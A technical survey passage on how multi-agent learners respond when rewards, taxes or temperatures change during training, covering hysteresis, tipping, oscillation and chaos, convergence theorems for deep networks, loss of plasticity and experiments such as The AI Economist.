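The agents keep following their current equilibrium when the weight rises to 3, because that equilibrium still exists. But the higher weight also creates a second stable equilibrium, and a disturbance or a later change in payoffs could move the agents there. They would then stay until the weight fell back below 2.35. A developer who strengthens a reward to make behaviour more decisive may therefore also make mistakes harder to reverse.

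Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues prove that agents of this type still choose an unwanted action with positive probability, however high the tax on it, whereas deleting the action reduces that probability to zero. Deletion also removes any equilibrium that depends on the action.

### A temporary tax with a permanent effect

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example of hysteresis with two different players. If both choose their first action, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose their second action, they earn 5 and 4. Otherwise neither earns anything. Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their first actions, and let T₁ and T₂ be their temperatures. At equilibrium,

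x = 1/(1 + e^(−(15y − 5)/T₁))

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(6x − 4)/T₂)).

The second temperature stays at 2. The first starts at 1, rises slowly to 5 and returns to 1.

| T₁ | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| just below 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| just above 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1, at the end | 0.997 | 0.73 |

Initially there are three equilibria, at x ≈ 0.05, 0.39 and 0.997, and the middle one is unstable. The lower two merge and disappear at T₁ ≈ 1.51, a value given by a formula in the paper, and the players move to the remaining equilibrium. As T₁ rises further, that equilibrium shifts toward even randomisation. When T₁ falls again, it moves continuously to x ≈ 0.997.

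The temperature changes in this experiment are equivalent to taxes on rewards. Choices depend only on rewards divided by temperature, so taxing away 80% of a player's rewards has the same effect as multiplying its temperature by five. If both players have a natural temperature of 1, player 2 faces a constant 50% tax, while player 1's tax rises from 0 to 80% and returns to 0. A tax of just over 34% on player 1 would have been enough to pass the fold.

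A designer who can't locate the fold can use the slope of the logistic response to estimate a safe value of T₁. A change in x that passes through player 2's response and back through player 1's is multiplied by at most (6/8) · (15/(4T₁)), or about 2.81/T₁. This factor is below 1 when T₁ is above 2.81, which corresponds to a 64% tax, so there is only one equilibrium in that range.

Before tax, the two players' combined payoff rises from about 7.5 to 8.7. Player 1's payoff rises from 4.2 to 7.3, but player 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

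The change can be reversed. Results by Yang and colleagues show that the players can return to their second actions if player 2's temperature is below about 1.44 while player 1's temperature rises and falls. In tax terms, the designer removes the tax on player 2, raises player 1's tax to 80% and withdraws it, then restores the tax on player 2. This returns both the parameters and the behaviour to where they started. If restoring one parameter doesn't restore the behaviour, developers may still be able to do so by also changing another.

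### The danger of operating near an edge

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, proposed moving players to a better equilibrium by changing their taxes gradually. They require the changes to be "adiabatically" slow, so that play stays at equilibrium by moving to the nearest one after each small change. In one game, they found tax paths along which every small change makes both players better off, so each player would agree to every step. In another, one player first loses and later gains. They suggest compensating that player with money from a bond, which both players repay at the end.

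Wolpert and colleagues also warn against settling near an edge of the equilibrium surface, where a fold is close. Small outside disturbances to the parameters can push the system over the edge, and slowly restoring the original values afterwards doesn't bring back the original equilibrium. They conclude that it may be worth staying away from such edges even if that means a lower total payoff.

Random learning errors can also push a population across the boundary, even when the parameters don't change. In the technology game, the boundary is 0.20 below the upper equilibrium at T = 0.40 but only 0.09 below it at T = 0.42. The pull toward the equilibrium is also weaker at T = 0.42, so noisy updates scatter the population more widely. The population could therefore cross the boundary even if T never reaches the fold at 0.425. A slower schedule keeps T near the fold for longer, which gives the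 population more chances to cross.

### When exploration leads to a worse equilibrium

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study when a temporary rise in temperature moves agents to a better equilibrium. This depends on whether the surface formed by all the equilibria, at all combinations of the agents' temperatures, is in one piece.

One example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 2. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting hare is safer. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting hare earns 1.75 on average and hunting stag earns 1.5. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant*.

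If both hunters have the same temperature and start at the stag equilibrium, the fold for their payoffs is at T ≈ 0.36. When the temperature rises past this point, the probability of hunting stag drops from 0.82 to about 0.02. After the temperature returns to zero, the hunters earn 1.5 instead of 3.

No schedule of slowly changing temperatures can return the hunters to the stag equilibrium. Their interests are aligned, since both prefer stag, and Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the surface for such games has two separate pieces. At high temperatures only the piece containing the risk-dominant equilibrium remains, so a large enough temporary rise always ends there, even if only one of the two agents explores. To restore the stag equilibrium, the developers would have to change the payoffs relative to each other. At very low temperatures, for example, they could add a bonus of slightly more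 than 1.5 for hunting stag and remove it afterwards.

Exploration can also help agents in games with aligned interests. If both agents prefer the risk-dominant equilibrium, the same process moves them from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, temporary exploration multiplies every agent's payoff by at least M in some potential games and divides it by at least M in others.

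When the agents prefer different equilibria, as in the example of Yang and colleagues, the surface is connected, and the outcome depends on how much and when each agent explores. Its folds have the shape of a *cusp*. The simplest equation for a cusp, which Harré and colleagues use in their survey, is

−x³ + u₁x + u₂ = 0.

With u₁ = 1, moving u₂ from −1 to 1 takes the system past a fold, and x jumps. But if u₁ is first lowered to −1, the system has only one equilibrium at each value of u₂. Moving u₂ to 1 and then returning u₁ to 1 leads to the same final state without a jump. This route requires two adjustable parameters, and the developers have to know roughly where the cusp is.

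Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated a potential game with ten actions per player, with runs starting from a grid of 100 different policies. Before exploration, the runs settled at several different equilibria. After the temperature rose and fell once, they all ended at the same one, which happened to be the best. This is encouraging for that game, but the Stag Hunt shows why developers shouldn't treat agreement between runs as a sign of a good equilibrium.

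### Rate-induced tipping

A fold causes a jump at any speed of parameter change. In *rate-induced tipping*, the jump happens only when the parameters change too fast. A stable equilibrium exists at every parameter value along the way, and the agents would follow it if the change were slow. When the change is fast, the boundary of the equilibrium's basin of attraction moves past the agents and leaves them outside it.

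In a constructed example that extends the Stag Hunt, two agents at T = 0.35 hunt stag with probability 0.88. The developers want to lower the temperature to 0.05 and charge each agent 0.7 whenever it hunts stag. With both changes in place, there is still a stable equilibrium at which the agents hunt stag with probability 0.997, but the boundary is now at 0.93, above the agents' starting probability of 0.88.

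- If the developers lower the temperature first and wait, the probability rises almost to 1. They can then introduce the charge at any speed, and the agents keep hunting stag.
- If they make both changes at once, the agents are still at 0.88, below the new boundary, and they switch to hare.
- If they introduce the charge first, the stag equilibrium vanishes in a fold when the charge passes 0.02, and waiting doesn't help.

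At α = 0.01, the agents need about 90 updates at the lower temperature to move from 0.88 to above 0.93. A developer who waits 200 updates before introducing the charge therefore gets the opposite behaviour from one who waits 20, even though both finish with the same parameters.

Changing the parameters slowly prevents this kind of jump as long as the agents' lag stays smaller than their distance from the boundary. Developers who know where the boundary is can therefore use the earlier bound on the lag as a test. Strongly monotone games don't have this problem because their only equilibrium attracts play from every starting point. A fast change can make the agents lag far behind, but they will still converge to the equilibrium.

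### The onset of oscillation in the inspection game

The regularised inspection game has no folds. The product of its two eigenvalues is τ² + 1 + λ, which is never zero for a positive penalty λ, so the equilibrium always exists and moves smoothly. It can still lose stability, because the worker and the monitor learn in finite steps. Simultaneous updates are stable only if the step size α is below 2τ/(τ² + 1 + λ), and this limit falls as the penalty rises. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the equilibrium loses stability at λ ≈ 2.99, however slowly the penalty rises.

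| Penalty λ | Size of a small displacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | halves every 280 updates |
| 2.9 | halves every 6,200 updates |
| 2.99 | stays the same |
| 4 | doubles every 550 updates |

At λ = 4, the agents complete a loop about every 56 updates, and each loop is about 7% wider than the last. The violation rate eventually swings between 0 and about 0.35, around an equilibrium of 0.171. A developer who calculates h(λ) but not the eigenvalues would expect a violation rate close to 0.171 and would not foresee these swings.

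A slow rise in the penalty can hide the instability for a while. Suppose the updates have no noise and the penalty λ rises steadily from 1. The circling shrinks until λ reaches 2.99 and then grows, but it has to undo the earlier shrinking, so it regains its original size only when λ is near 5, whatever the speed of the rise. Noise keeps restarting the circling, so the oscillation would appear earlier in a real training run. A penalty of 4 could therefore look safe in a noise-free simulation when it isn't.

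This change is easy to reverse, unlike a jump at a fold. If the penalty falls below 2.99 again, the loops shrink and the agents return to the equilibrium.

Smaller steps prevent the instability. With α_n = n^(−0.6), the step size falls below the limit for λ = 4 after about 215 updates, and the agents then settle. The step size only has to stay below the limit for the highest penalty the developers intend to use, so it needn't shrink forever. Stronger regularisation would also work, but it would move the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

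Smaller steps don't prevent every oscillation. In the leader-follower game of Fiez and Ratliff, a pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis as the ratio of the players' speeds falls below 2. Reducing both step sizes by the same factor then only slows the outward spiral.

### From oscillation to chaos

Some learning rules move from a stable equilibrium to chaos as a single number grows. The standard example is a large population that chooses between two routes, each of which becomes more costly as more people use it. Let x be the share on route 1 and b its equilibrium value. Under a common rule called *multiplicative weights*, agents move toward the cheaper route by

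x ← x/(x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))).

The number a combines the learning rate, the population size and the scale of the costs, so increasing the weight on all costs raises a even if the learning rate stays the same.

Each update multiplies a small displacement from the equilibrium b by 1 − ab(1 − b). When a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), this factor is below −1. Everyone then overreacts to the last round's congestion, so small displacements change sign and grow each round. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) reports that the equilibrium attracts play from every mixed starting point when a is at or below this limit. Above it, periodic behaviour can develop, followed by chaos if a is large enough.

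For two equally good routes, b = 0.5 and the limit is a = 8. At a = 10, the population alternates between 86% and 14% on route 1. The average share is still 50%, but one route is always badly congested. The instability comes from the step size rather than from any conflict in the game, because this route choice is a potential game and small enough steps would have converged.

*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that a natural class of rules for adapting learning rates fails to prevent chaos. Under these rules, agents compare the average performance of the two routes so far. They take smaller steps when one route has been clearly worse, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the routes look similar, to explore.

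The flaw is that oscillation makes the routes look similar, because the cost differences cancel as the population swings back and forth across b, and the average difference tends to zero. The learning rate then approaches the value the rule assigns to a difference of zero, which is the highest value if the agents follow this reasoning. When the lowest allowed rate is high enough and b isn't 1/2, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that play is chaotic, meaning that there are uncountably many starting points such that play from any two of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close together and moves apart again. The time average of x still converges to b.

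This is consistent with the two-timescale theorem, which requires step sizes that shrink to zero, because these rates adapt but always stay above a positive minimum. A developer who relies on an adaptive learning rate for stability should check how small it can become, since adaptive rates don't necessarily shrink to zero.

Metaxas and Sapsis add a memory of risk to the same model. A rare, very costly event sometimes affects route 1, and its perceived probability rises with traffic. The agents keep a running estimate of this risk and add it to the route's cost. Each round, the estimate moves a fraction k of the way toward the latest signal, so a small k means a long memory.

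The speed of this estimate affects whether the equilibrium is stable. With b = 0.5 and a scaled risk signal of 2x (leaving out the small part that doesn't depend on traffic), linearising the paper's equations gives a stability limit of about a = 18.5 for a slow estimate (k = 0.2) and about a = 4.1 for a fast one (k = 0.8). Beyond the limit, the slow estimate leads to overshooting that alternates from round to round, while the fast one leads to cycles in traffic and perceived risk, much like those of violations and checks in the inspection game.

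They also find parameter values at which the equilibrium is stable but coexists with periodic or chaotic behaviour. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium then show only that small displacements die out. Agents that start further away, or that arrive from a parameter value where the equilibrium was unstable, may never reach it. In this model too, the time averages converge to the equilibrium even when play is chaotic.

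## Where the guarantees stop for deep networks

In the games above, an agent's policy was a single probability or a few numbers. A deep network computes its policy from thousands or millions of weights, and gradient updates act on those weights rather than directly on the policy. If x stands for the weights, deep multi-agent training violates nearly every assumption of the two-timescale theorem. Some of these violations are harmless because they don't affect the agents' behaviour.

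### Many weights, one policy

The theorem requires a single equilibrium h(λ) for each λ. A deep network almost never has a single equilibrium in its weights, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 100 different neurons therefore has about 10^158 equivalent arrangements.

This also rules out strong monotonicity, which Lamouri and colleagues use to prove that h is unique and smooth. All gradients are zero at two equivalent equilibria, so gradient updates don't move the two sets of weights closer together.

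Equivalent weights can also form a continuous curve. For example, a constructed network might have two weights, a and b, and an output p = ab that is the probability of some action. If training pulls p toward 0.2, every pair with ab = 0.2 is an equilibrium. The matrix J has a zero eigenvalue along this curve, so the formula for h′(λ) fails, just as it does at a fold. But the behaviour doesn't jump, because p is the same everywhere on the curve.

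Applying the theorem to p instead of the weights gives a unique equilibrium, but the speed of learning then depends on the weights. If g is the noisy gradient with respect to p, an update moves a by αgb and b by αga, and so moves p by about αg(a² + b²). With a = 2 and b = 0.1, the factor a² + b² is about 4. With both weights at 0.447, the policy is the same and the factor is 0.4, so the network responds to a change in λ a tenth as fast.

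Noise can move the network from the first pair to the second. Each update multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − α²g². With α = 0.01 and gradient noise of variance 1, that difference halves about every 6,900 updates. After 30,000 updates, p responds roughly nine times as slowly as at the start, and its lag behind a steadily moving λ is nine times as large. A developer who watched only the policy would not see this change, because p still averages about 0.2.

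Something similar happens in much larger networks. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) analyses an infinitely wide network that learns a fixed function in stages. When the network reaches the quadratic part of that function, a small fraction of the neurons grow significantly, and the rest rearrange in a way that preserves what the network has already learned.

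Steady behaviour is also hard to verify. Two networks can choose the same actions in every situation the agents currently meet but differ in situations they no longer meet. A deep policy that looks settled may therefore still be drifting in those unobserved situations, and a change in λ may bring them back. This can't happen in the inspection game, where a policy is one number.

### When the behaviour itself has several equilibria

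Ignoring equivalent weights doesn't help when the agents could settle into different behaviours, as in the Stag Hunt. The available theorems then show convergence to a set rather than a point. Mahadevan and colleagues first show that the updates approach a bounded invariant set, one that the average motion never leaves. They need unique equilibria only to shrink that set to a point. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses a version of Borkar's theorem in which the slow variable ends up among the stationary points, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

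Both results still require the fast variable to have a unique equilibrium. In actor-critic methods, the critic is the fast variable and the policy is the slow one. These methods can often meet the requirement because the fast problem is well behaved when the critic is linear.

If developers adjust a penalty more slowly than the policy learns, the policy learns on a middle timescale, and the theorem requires it to have a single attracting equilibrium at every λ. The actor-critic results establish only convergence to a set of stationary policies, and that convergence may be only approximate. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) cites an analysis in which reaching an ε-approximate stationary point takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, so reducing ε tenfold takes about 316 times as many.

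### Bounded weights, step sizes and noise

Boundedness is the easiest assumption to enforce. The proof of Mahadevan and colleagues avoids projection but requires gradients that grow no faster than the weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient for a is (0.2 − ab)b. Multiplying both weights by r and dividing the resulting gradient by r gives (0.2 − r²ab)b. The proof requires this expression to approach a limiting function as r increases, but it grows without limit, and it grows faster in networks with more layers.

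Developers can get around this with two common devices. If they clip every gradient to length at most C and also shrink the weights by a fraction ακ at each update (weight decay), then

‖x_{n+1}‖ ≤ (1 − ακ)‖x_n‖ + αC,

and the weights end up no larger than about C/κ. With C = 1 and κ = 0.01, the limit is 100. Weight decay also removes the curve of equivalent equilibria in the two-weight network, since it favours weights of equal size. The price is a small shift in the equilibrium, and clipping can add a bias of its own when the noise is lopsided.

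Developers often choose not to shrink step sizes to zero. Lamouri and colleagues note that in many applications developers prefer constant steps because the effect of the starting point then fades exponentially fast.

The noise assumptions are harder to check. The transition probabilities of the noise must change smoothly with the policies. An agent that always picks its highest-valued action breaks this condition, because a tiny change in its weights can switch the action. Sampling actions from a softened distribution avoids this problem.

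Stored data are a further problem. Many agents learn from a replay buffer of past experience, and the buffer's contents are part of the noise. If the buffer holds a million steps and each update adds one, it takes a million updates to replace data collected under old policies and old values of λ. The noise then depends on the past for longer than the agents do. The *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* proof makes explicit that noise averaged over its mixing time, the time it takes to stop depending on its past, must become negligible relative to the step size.

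Old data can make learning diverge even at a fixed λ. Chen and colleagues discuss the "deadly triad" of function approximation, data from a different policy, and updating estimates using other estimates. In known counterexamples, Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, diverges under these conditions even when the function is linear in its weights. The outer loop of Chen and colleagues' algorithm guards against this divergence.

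*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that single-agent convergence proofs don't carry over to agents that learn alongside others. The two-timescale theorem avoids this objection by including all the agents in x. But it then has to assume that the whole group settles at each value of λ, which is the assumption deep networks are least likely to satisfy.

### The optimiser's own timescales

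The theorem also assumes that the agents get enough updates before λ moves appreciably. How many they need depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Most deep networks don't train with the plain update x ← x + αv. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running average m of past gradients and follows that:

m ← ρm + (1 − ρ)v

x ← x + αm.

A common momentum setting is ρ = 0.9, which gives the average a memory of about ten updates. Agents that circle are sensitive to even this short delay, because each one reacts to where the other was a few updates ago, which pushes the loop outward. In the plain inspection game with small steps, momentum multiplies the growth rate of the circling by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 19 at ρ = 0.9.

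Momentum can also destabilise the regularised game. At λ = 4 and τ = 0.1, simultaneous updates are stable for step sizes below about 0.04 without momentum, but only below about 0.002 with momentum ρ = 0.9. At a step size of α = 0.01, the agents' distance from equilibrium halves every 920 updates without momentum but doubles about every 220 with it.

Adam, the most familiar adaptive optimiser, combines momentum with a second running average. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which it usually tracks with a memory of about 1,000 updates. If developers triple all the rewards, agents using plain gradient updates learn three times as fast from then on. With Adam, they learn up to three times as fast at first, but only about 1.2 times as fast after 1,000 updates. In the inspection game at λ = 4 and α = 0.01, the agents complete a loop in about 280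 updates, so Adam's memory is longer than a full loop, even though Adam is supposed to adjust fast enough to follow the agents' motion.

A network can also learn different parts of a task at very different speeds. In Gerbelot and Mourrat's network, the output layer trains 1/ε times as fast as the first layer. With the problem's coefficients set to 1, the network learns the constant part of its target in a time of about ε·ln(1/ε) and most of the linear part in about √ε·ln(1/ε)/4. It begins to learn the quadratic part on a timescale of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, these times are roughly 0.0009, 0.023 and 0.1. A parameter that changes slowly compared with the first stage of learning may therefore change quickly compared with the last. A network whose error has levelled off may also be between stages rather than finished learning.

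### What has been proved for networks

The strongest results for games with many states still use functions that are linear in their weights. The bound of Chen and colleagues and the main application of Mahadevan and colleagues are both of this kind. For nonlinear networks, the proofs depend on extreme width, a special type of game or a very simple task.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves global convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium for zero-sum games between two-layer networks. The payoff must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, but it need not be well behaved as a function of the weights, a structure the paper calls hidden convexity. The two players may interact only through a bilinear term. The networks must also have smooth activation functions, start from suitable random Gaussian weights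 and update in turn.

The proof bounds how far the weights move during training. If they stay close enough to their random starting values, small changes in the weights can still change the outputs in every relevant direction. This requires a width of order n³ divided by the input dimension, where n is the number of training samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the strength of convexity. For 1,000 samples of dimension 100, that is about ten million neurons.

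At a fixed penalty, the regularised inspection game has the required form once it is rescaled to be zero-sum. The unregularised game doesn't, because its payoffs are linear in each agent's probability. Even with the regulariser, the guaranteed convergence could be slow, because the number of updates grows with the cube of the ratio between the payoff's smoothness and convexity constants. At λ = 4 and τ = 0.1, this ratio is around 50 and its cube is around 125,000. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement-learning agents generate new data as their policies change.

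Another line of work represents each player as a very large crowd of candidate strategies. Each candidate follows its gradient against the opponent's whole crowd and also moves at random. In the limit of infinitely many candidates, this becomes a *mean-field* model, and similar models describe the neurons in very wide two-layer networks. The random motion acts as a regulariser and guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

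It doesn't guarantee that the players reach it. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, give a counterexample in which one player lowers and the other raises

f(x, y) = kxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

Without noise, play approaches a single loop from every starting point except the origin, and the loop stays between about 1.7 and 2.4 from the origin. If the coupling k is strong enough and the noise weak enough, crowds that start close to the loop follow it forever. The time average of play on the noiseless loop is zero, which is also each crowd's average position at the equilibrium, so a running average would again make training look settled.

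Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*, prove that play does converge, exponentially fast, if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Their theorem covers strategies on a space that wraps around at its edges, and they note that the counterexample also applies on that space. One game can therefore have both an equilibrium that attracts nearby play and a loop that holds play elsewhere.

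They also prove a version for a finite crowd of N candidates. The error falls at a rate that doesn't depend on N, down to a floor that shrinks as N grows. This guarantee lasts only for a time e^(θN), where θ depends on the game, because random motion eventually carries a finite crowd away from the equilibrium. If θ were 0.01, the guarantee would last for about 22,000 time units with 1,000 candidates, but for fewer than 3 with 100.

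Giving the two players different speeds can help. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, prove global convergence at a finite speed ratio when the payoff is strongly convex-concave outside some ball. Their result also depends on the ratio and on the strength of the regularisation. These extra conditions matter, because the counterexample of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien curves the right way in each player's own strategy once |x| and |y| are above 1. (In both papers the speeds are those of the two players, not of the agents and λ.)

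*Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) instead has several players follow gradients averaged over time. Averaging is less attractive when λ changes, because a long average includes gradients from earlier versions of the game.

Theorems about very wide but finite networks usually cover a limited training time. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) bounds the errors of a wide actor-critic up to a fixed time T, with constants that depend on T. A developer who extends training to follow a slower schedule therefore needs a new constant, and possibly a wider network.

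Marion and Berthier (2023), in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, show convergence without needing a very wide network. They train the output layer of a shallow network much faster than its first layer, so the outputs are always close to the best fit for the current features. This network can learn any piecewise constant function of one variable. If the function has five equal intervals, about 240 neurons are enough for a 90% chance of success.

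The required separation of speeds is far less practical. With that many neurons, a target with values and jumps of about 1, and a moderate error tolerance, the bound on the ratio of speeds is of order 10^(−26) times an unspecified constant. In the paper's simulations, ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached the optimum when the speeds were well separated and could fail when they weren't, so the effect is probably real but needs far less separation than the theorem requires. The theorem covers only one network learning a fixed target, with no opponent and no moving parameter.

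### When the agents become slower than the parameter

All the tracking bounds assume that agents keep their ability to learn. Neural networks can lose this ability during long training on changing tasks, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. If the agents learn more slowly over time while λ keeps changing at the same rate, a schedule that was slow enough at the beginning may be too fast later.

One cause is growth in the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes work that ties loss of plasticity to a falling effective step size as the weights get larger. In a layer whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, doubling the weights halves both the gradient and the relative effect of a given step, so plain gradient updates change the layer a quarter as fast at the same α. The paper reports that raising the effective step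 size again can restore much of the network's early ability to learn.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives gradients that shrink in proportion to 1/k as training continues. If agents initially adapt 100 times as fast as λ changes and their speed falls at this rate, they become slower than λ once k passes 100.

The most direct multi-agent evidence comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*. They trained two cooperating agents on five payoff matrices in turn and then returned to the first. The agents used QMIX, in which a mixing network combines their separate value estimates into one for the team. After the return, the error levelled off well above what the agents had first reached on that matrix. Gradients were close to zero and the weights had grown large. A network that started from random weights did better than the previously trained one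 with the same training budget.

Changes in the networks caused this failure, although it looks like hysteresis. The payoffs and equilibria had returned to their starting values, so an analysis of the game alone could not have predicted the failure. Reversing the schedule for λ would not repair it.

Liu and colleagues trace much of the damage to stagnant neurons, whose gradients are small relative to their weights, and find most of them in the mixing network. The error rose when they artificially created more of these neurons, which shows that stagnant neurons can do harm but doesn't establish that they caused the original decline. To repair the network, they freeze each stagnant neuron, add a new one beside it and cancel the new neuron's initial output, so the repair doesn't immediately change the policy.

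The effect isn't always large. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, repeated a sequence of ten tasks for more than ten billion steps. Performance and the share of active neurons both declined, but less than in earlier single-agent studies. The paper conjectures that using a separate output layer for each task protected the shared part of the network. When a penalty changes continuously, there are no separate tasks to assign such layers to. Both experiments switched tasks abruptly, so neither measures how much plasticity agents lose when a parameter drifts.

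Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training, so the risk is not confined to late in a run. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity, and a remedy for slow learning would not necessarily stabilize them.

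Other learners may add to the problem. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. For example, agents can overfit to early coordination habits, and shared weights can make the network's internal features less varied. The paper also notes that applications to multi-agent coordination are still rare.

### Whether local guarantees are enough

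A practitioner could reply that none of this matters much, because developers rarely need agents to converge from every starting point. They want to change λ a little in agents that already behave acceptably. If the current behaviour is a stable equilibrium, the lag bound applies within its basin of attraction. Seo and colleagues show that such basins exist in a broad class of zero-sum games where global convergence fails. Equivalent weights don't affect this argument as long as the behaviour recovers from small disturbances.

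This is a good argument, and it probably explains many successful runs. But it depends on how fast behaviour recovers, how far the equilibrium moves as λ changes, and how large the basin is. No current theorem gives these quantities for a deep network, so developers would have to measure them.

To measure recovery, developers can hold λ fixed, disturb the policies slightly and record how long the behaviour takes to return. If the distance to equilibrium halves every 5,000 updates, then αμ ≈ 0.00014. They can find the slope ℓ of the equilibrium map by letting the agents settle at two nearby values of λ. With this recovery rate and ℓ = 0.25, keeping the lag below 0.01 means changing λ by at most 0.0000055 per update, so raising λ from 1 to 4 takes about 540,000 updates. If recovery later slows to 20,000 updates per halving, the same schedule produces a lag of 0.04. The developers therefore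 have to repeat the measurement during training and at several values of λ.

The size of the basin of attraction is the hardest to establish. Larger disturbances and different starting policies can reveal another equilibrium or a loop, but failing to find one proves little in a space with millions of dimensions. Comparisons of the resulting policies should use action probabilities rather than weights, and include situations that the agents rarely meet at the current λ but would meet after the change.

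Finally, agents whose behaviour has stopped changing may not have reached an equilibrium, since agents that have lost their plasticity also stop changing. Developers can test for this by freezing all the agents but one and training a new network in its place. If the new network gets more reward than the agent it replaced, the old agent had stopped learning before it reached a best response.

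## Experiments on deep multi-agent training with changing rewards

### Taxes that change while the agents learn

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained four or ten agents together with a planner that taxed them. The agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Almost everything they do requires labour. The planner taxes income in seven brackets and returns the revenue in equal shares. The agents learn to maximise their own utility after tax, while the planner learns to maximise social welfare, measured for example as productivity multiplied by equality.

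The slow variable is the planner's policy for setting tax rates, not the rates themselves, which the planner resets ten times in each simulated run of 1,000 time steps. For each batch of data, the agents' shared network gets 40 updates with a step size of 0.0003, and the planner's network gets 4 with a step size of 0.0001, so the agents nominally learn 30 times as fast as the planner.

The agents also observe the current tax rates, so their network learns a response to each set of rates, which is a rough version of the equilibrium map h(λ). Their behaviour can then change as soon as the rates do, without further training. This only works for rates similar to those in training, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues introduced the taxes in stages.

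In the first phase there were no taxes, and the penalty for labour rose gradually. (The paper gives the length of this phase as both 25 and 50 million steps.) Many actions require labour and few earn money, so an unskilled agent that faces the full penalty from the start may learn to do nothing. Taxes then applied for another billion steps. The cap on the planner's tax rates started at 10% and rose over 27 million steps. A bonus for randomness, which declined over 50 million steps, kept the planner's early choices varied, so the agents experienced many tax rates before the planner began to optimise them.

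Each batch covers 6,000 simulation steps, so the cap rose over about 4,500 batches, during which the agents' network received about 180,000 updates. If the cap rose evenly to 100%, it rose by 0.02 percentage points per batch.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in a simpler economy, where 100 agents each decide only how much to work. The learned taxes closely matched the optimal tax given by a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula accounts for how people change their work when taxes change, so the planner reached the same outcome as a leader that anticipates the agents' response. Slow learning alone doesn't produce that outcome. The more likely explanation is that the agents see the new rates and respond to them before the planner receives its reward.

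In the full economy with four agents, the learned taxes beat Saez's by more than 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this ranking depends on the measure of welfare and on the actions available in the simulation.

These comparisons use finished tax policies, so they don't show how much introducing taxes gradually contributed. The agents may also have had little to track late in training. Between 250 million and one billion samples, the planner raised the rates in three brackets, but the distribution of pre-tax income hardly changed.

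### A planner whose rewards are switched off

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) comes closest to a reversal test. Two learners play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and a planner adds rewards or penalties to make them cooperate. After 4,000 episodes the planner is switched off, and the learners continue for another 4,000. Each learner has a single adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating, so the learners aren't deep networks.

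The planner and the learners both use a step size of 0.01, so the design does not rely on two timescales. Instead, the planner calculates how its payments will change the learners' next update and adjusts the payments so that this update raises the learners' total reward.

In all three games, each player receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The games differ in the rewards players receive when only one defects. The table shows the probability that both cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

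| Game | Without the planner | With the planner | After switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

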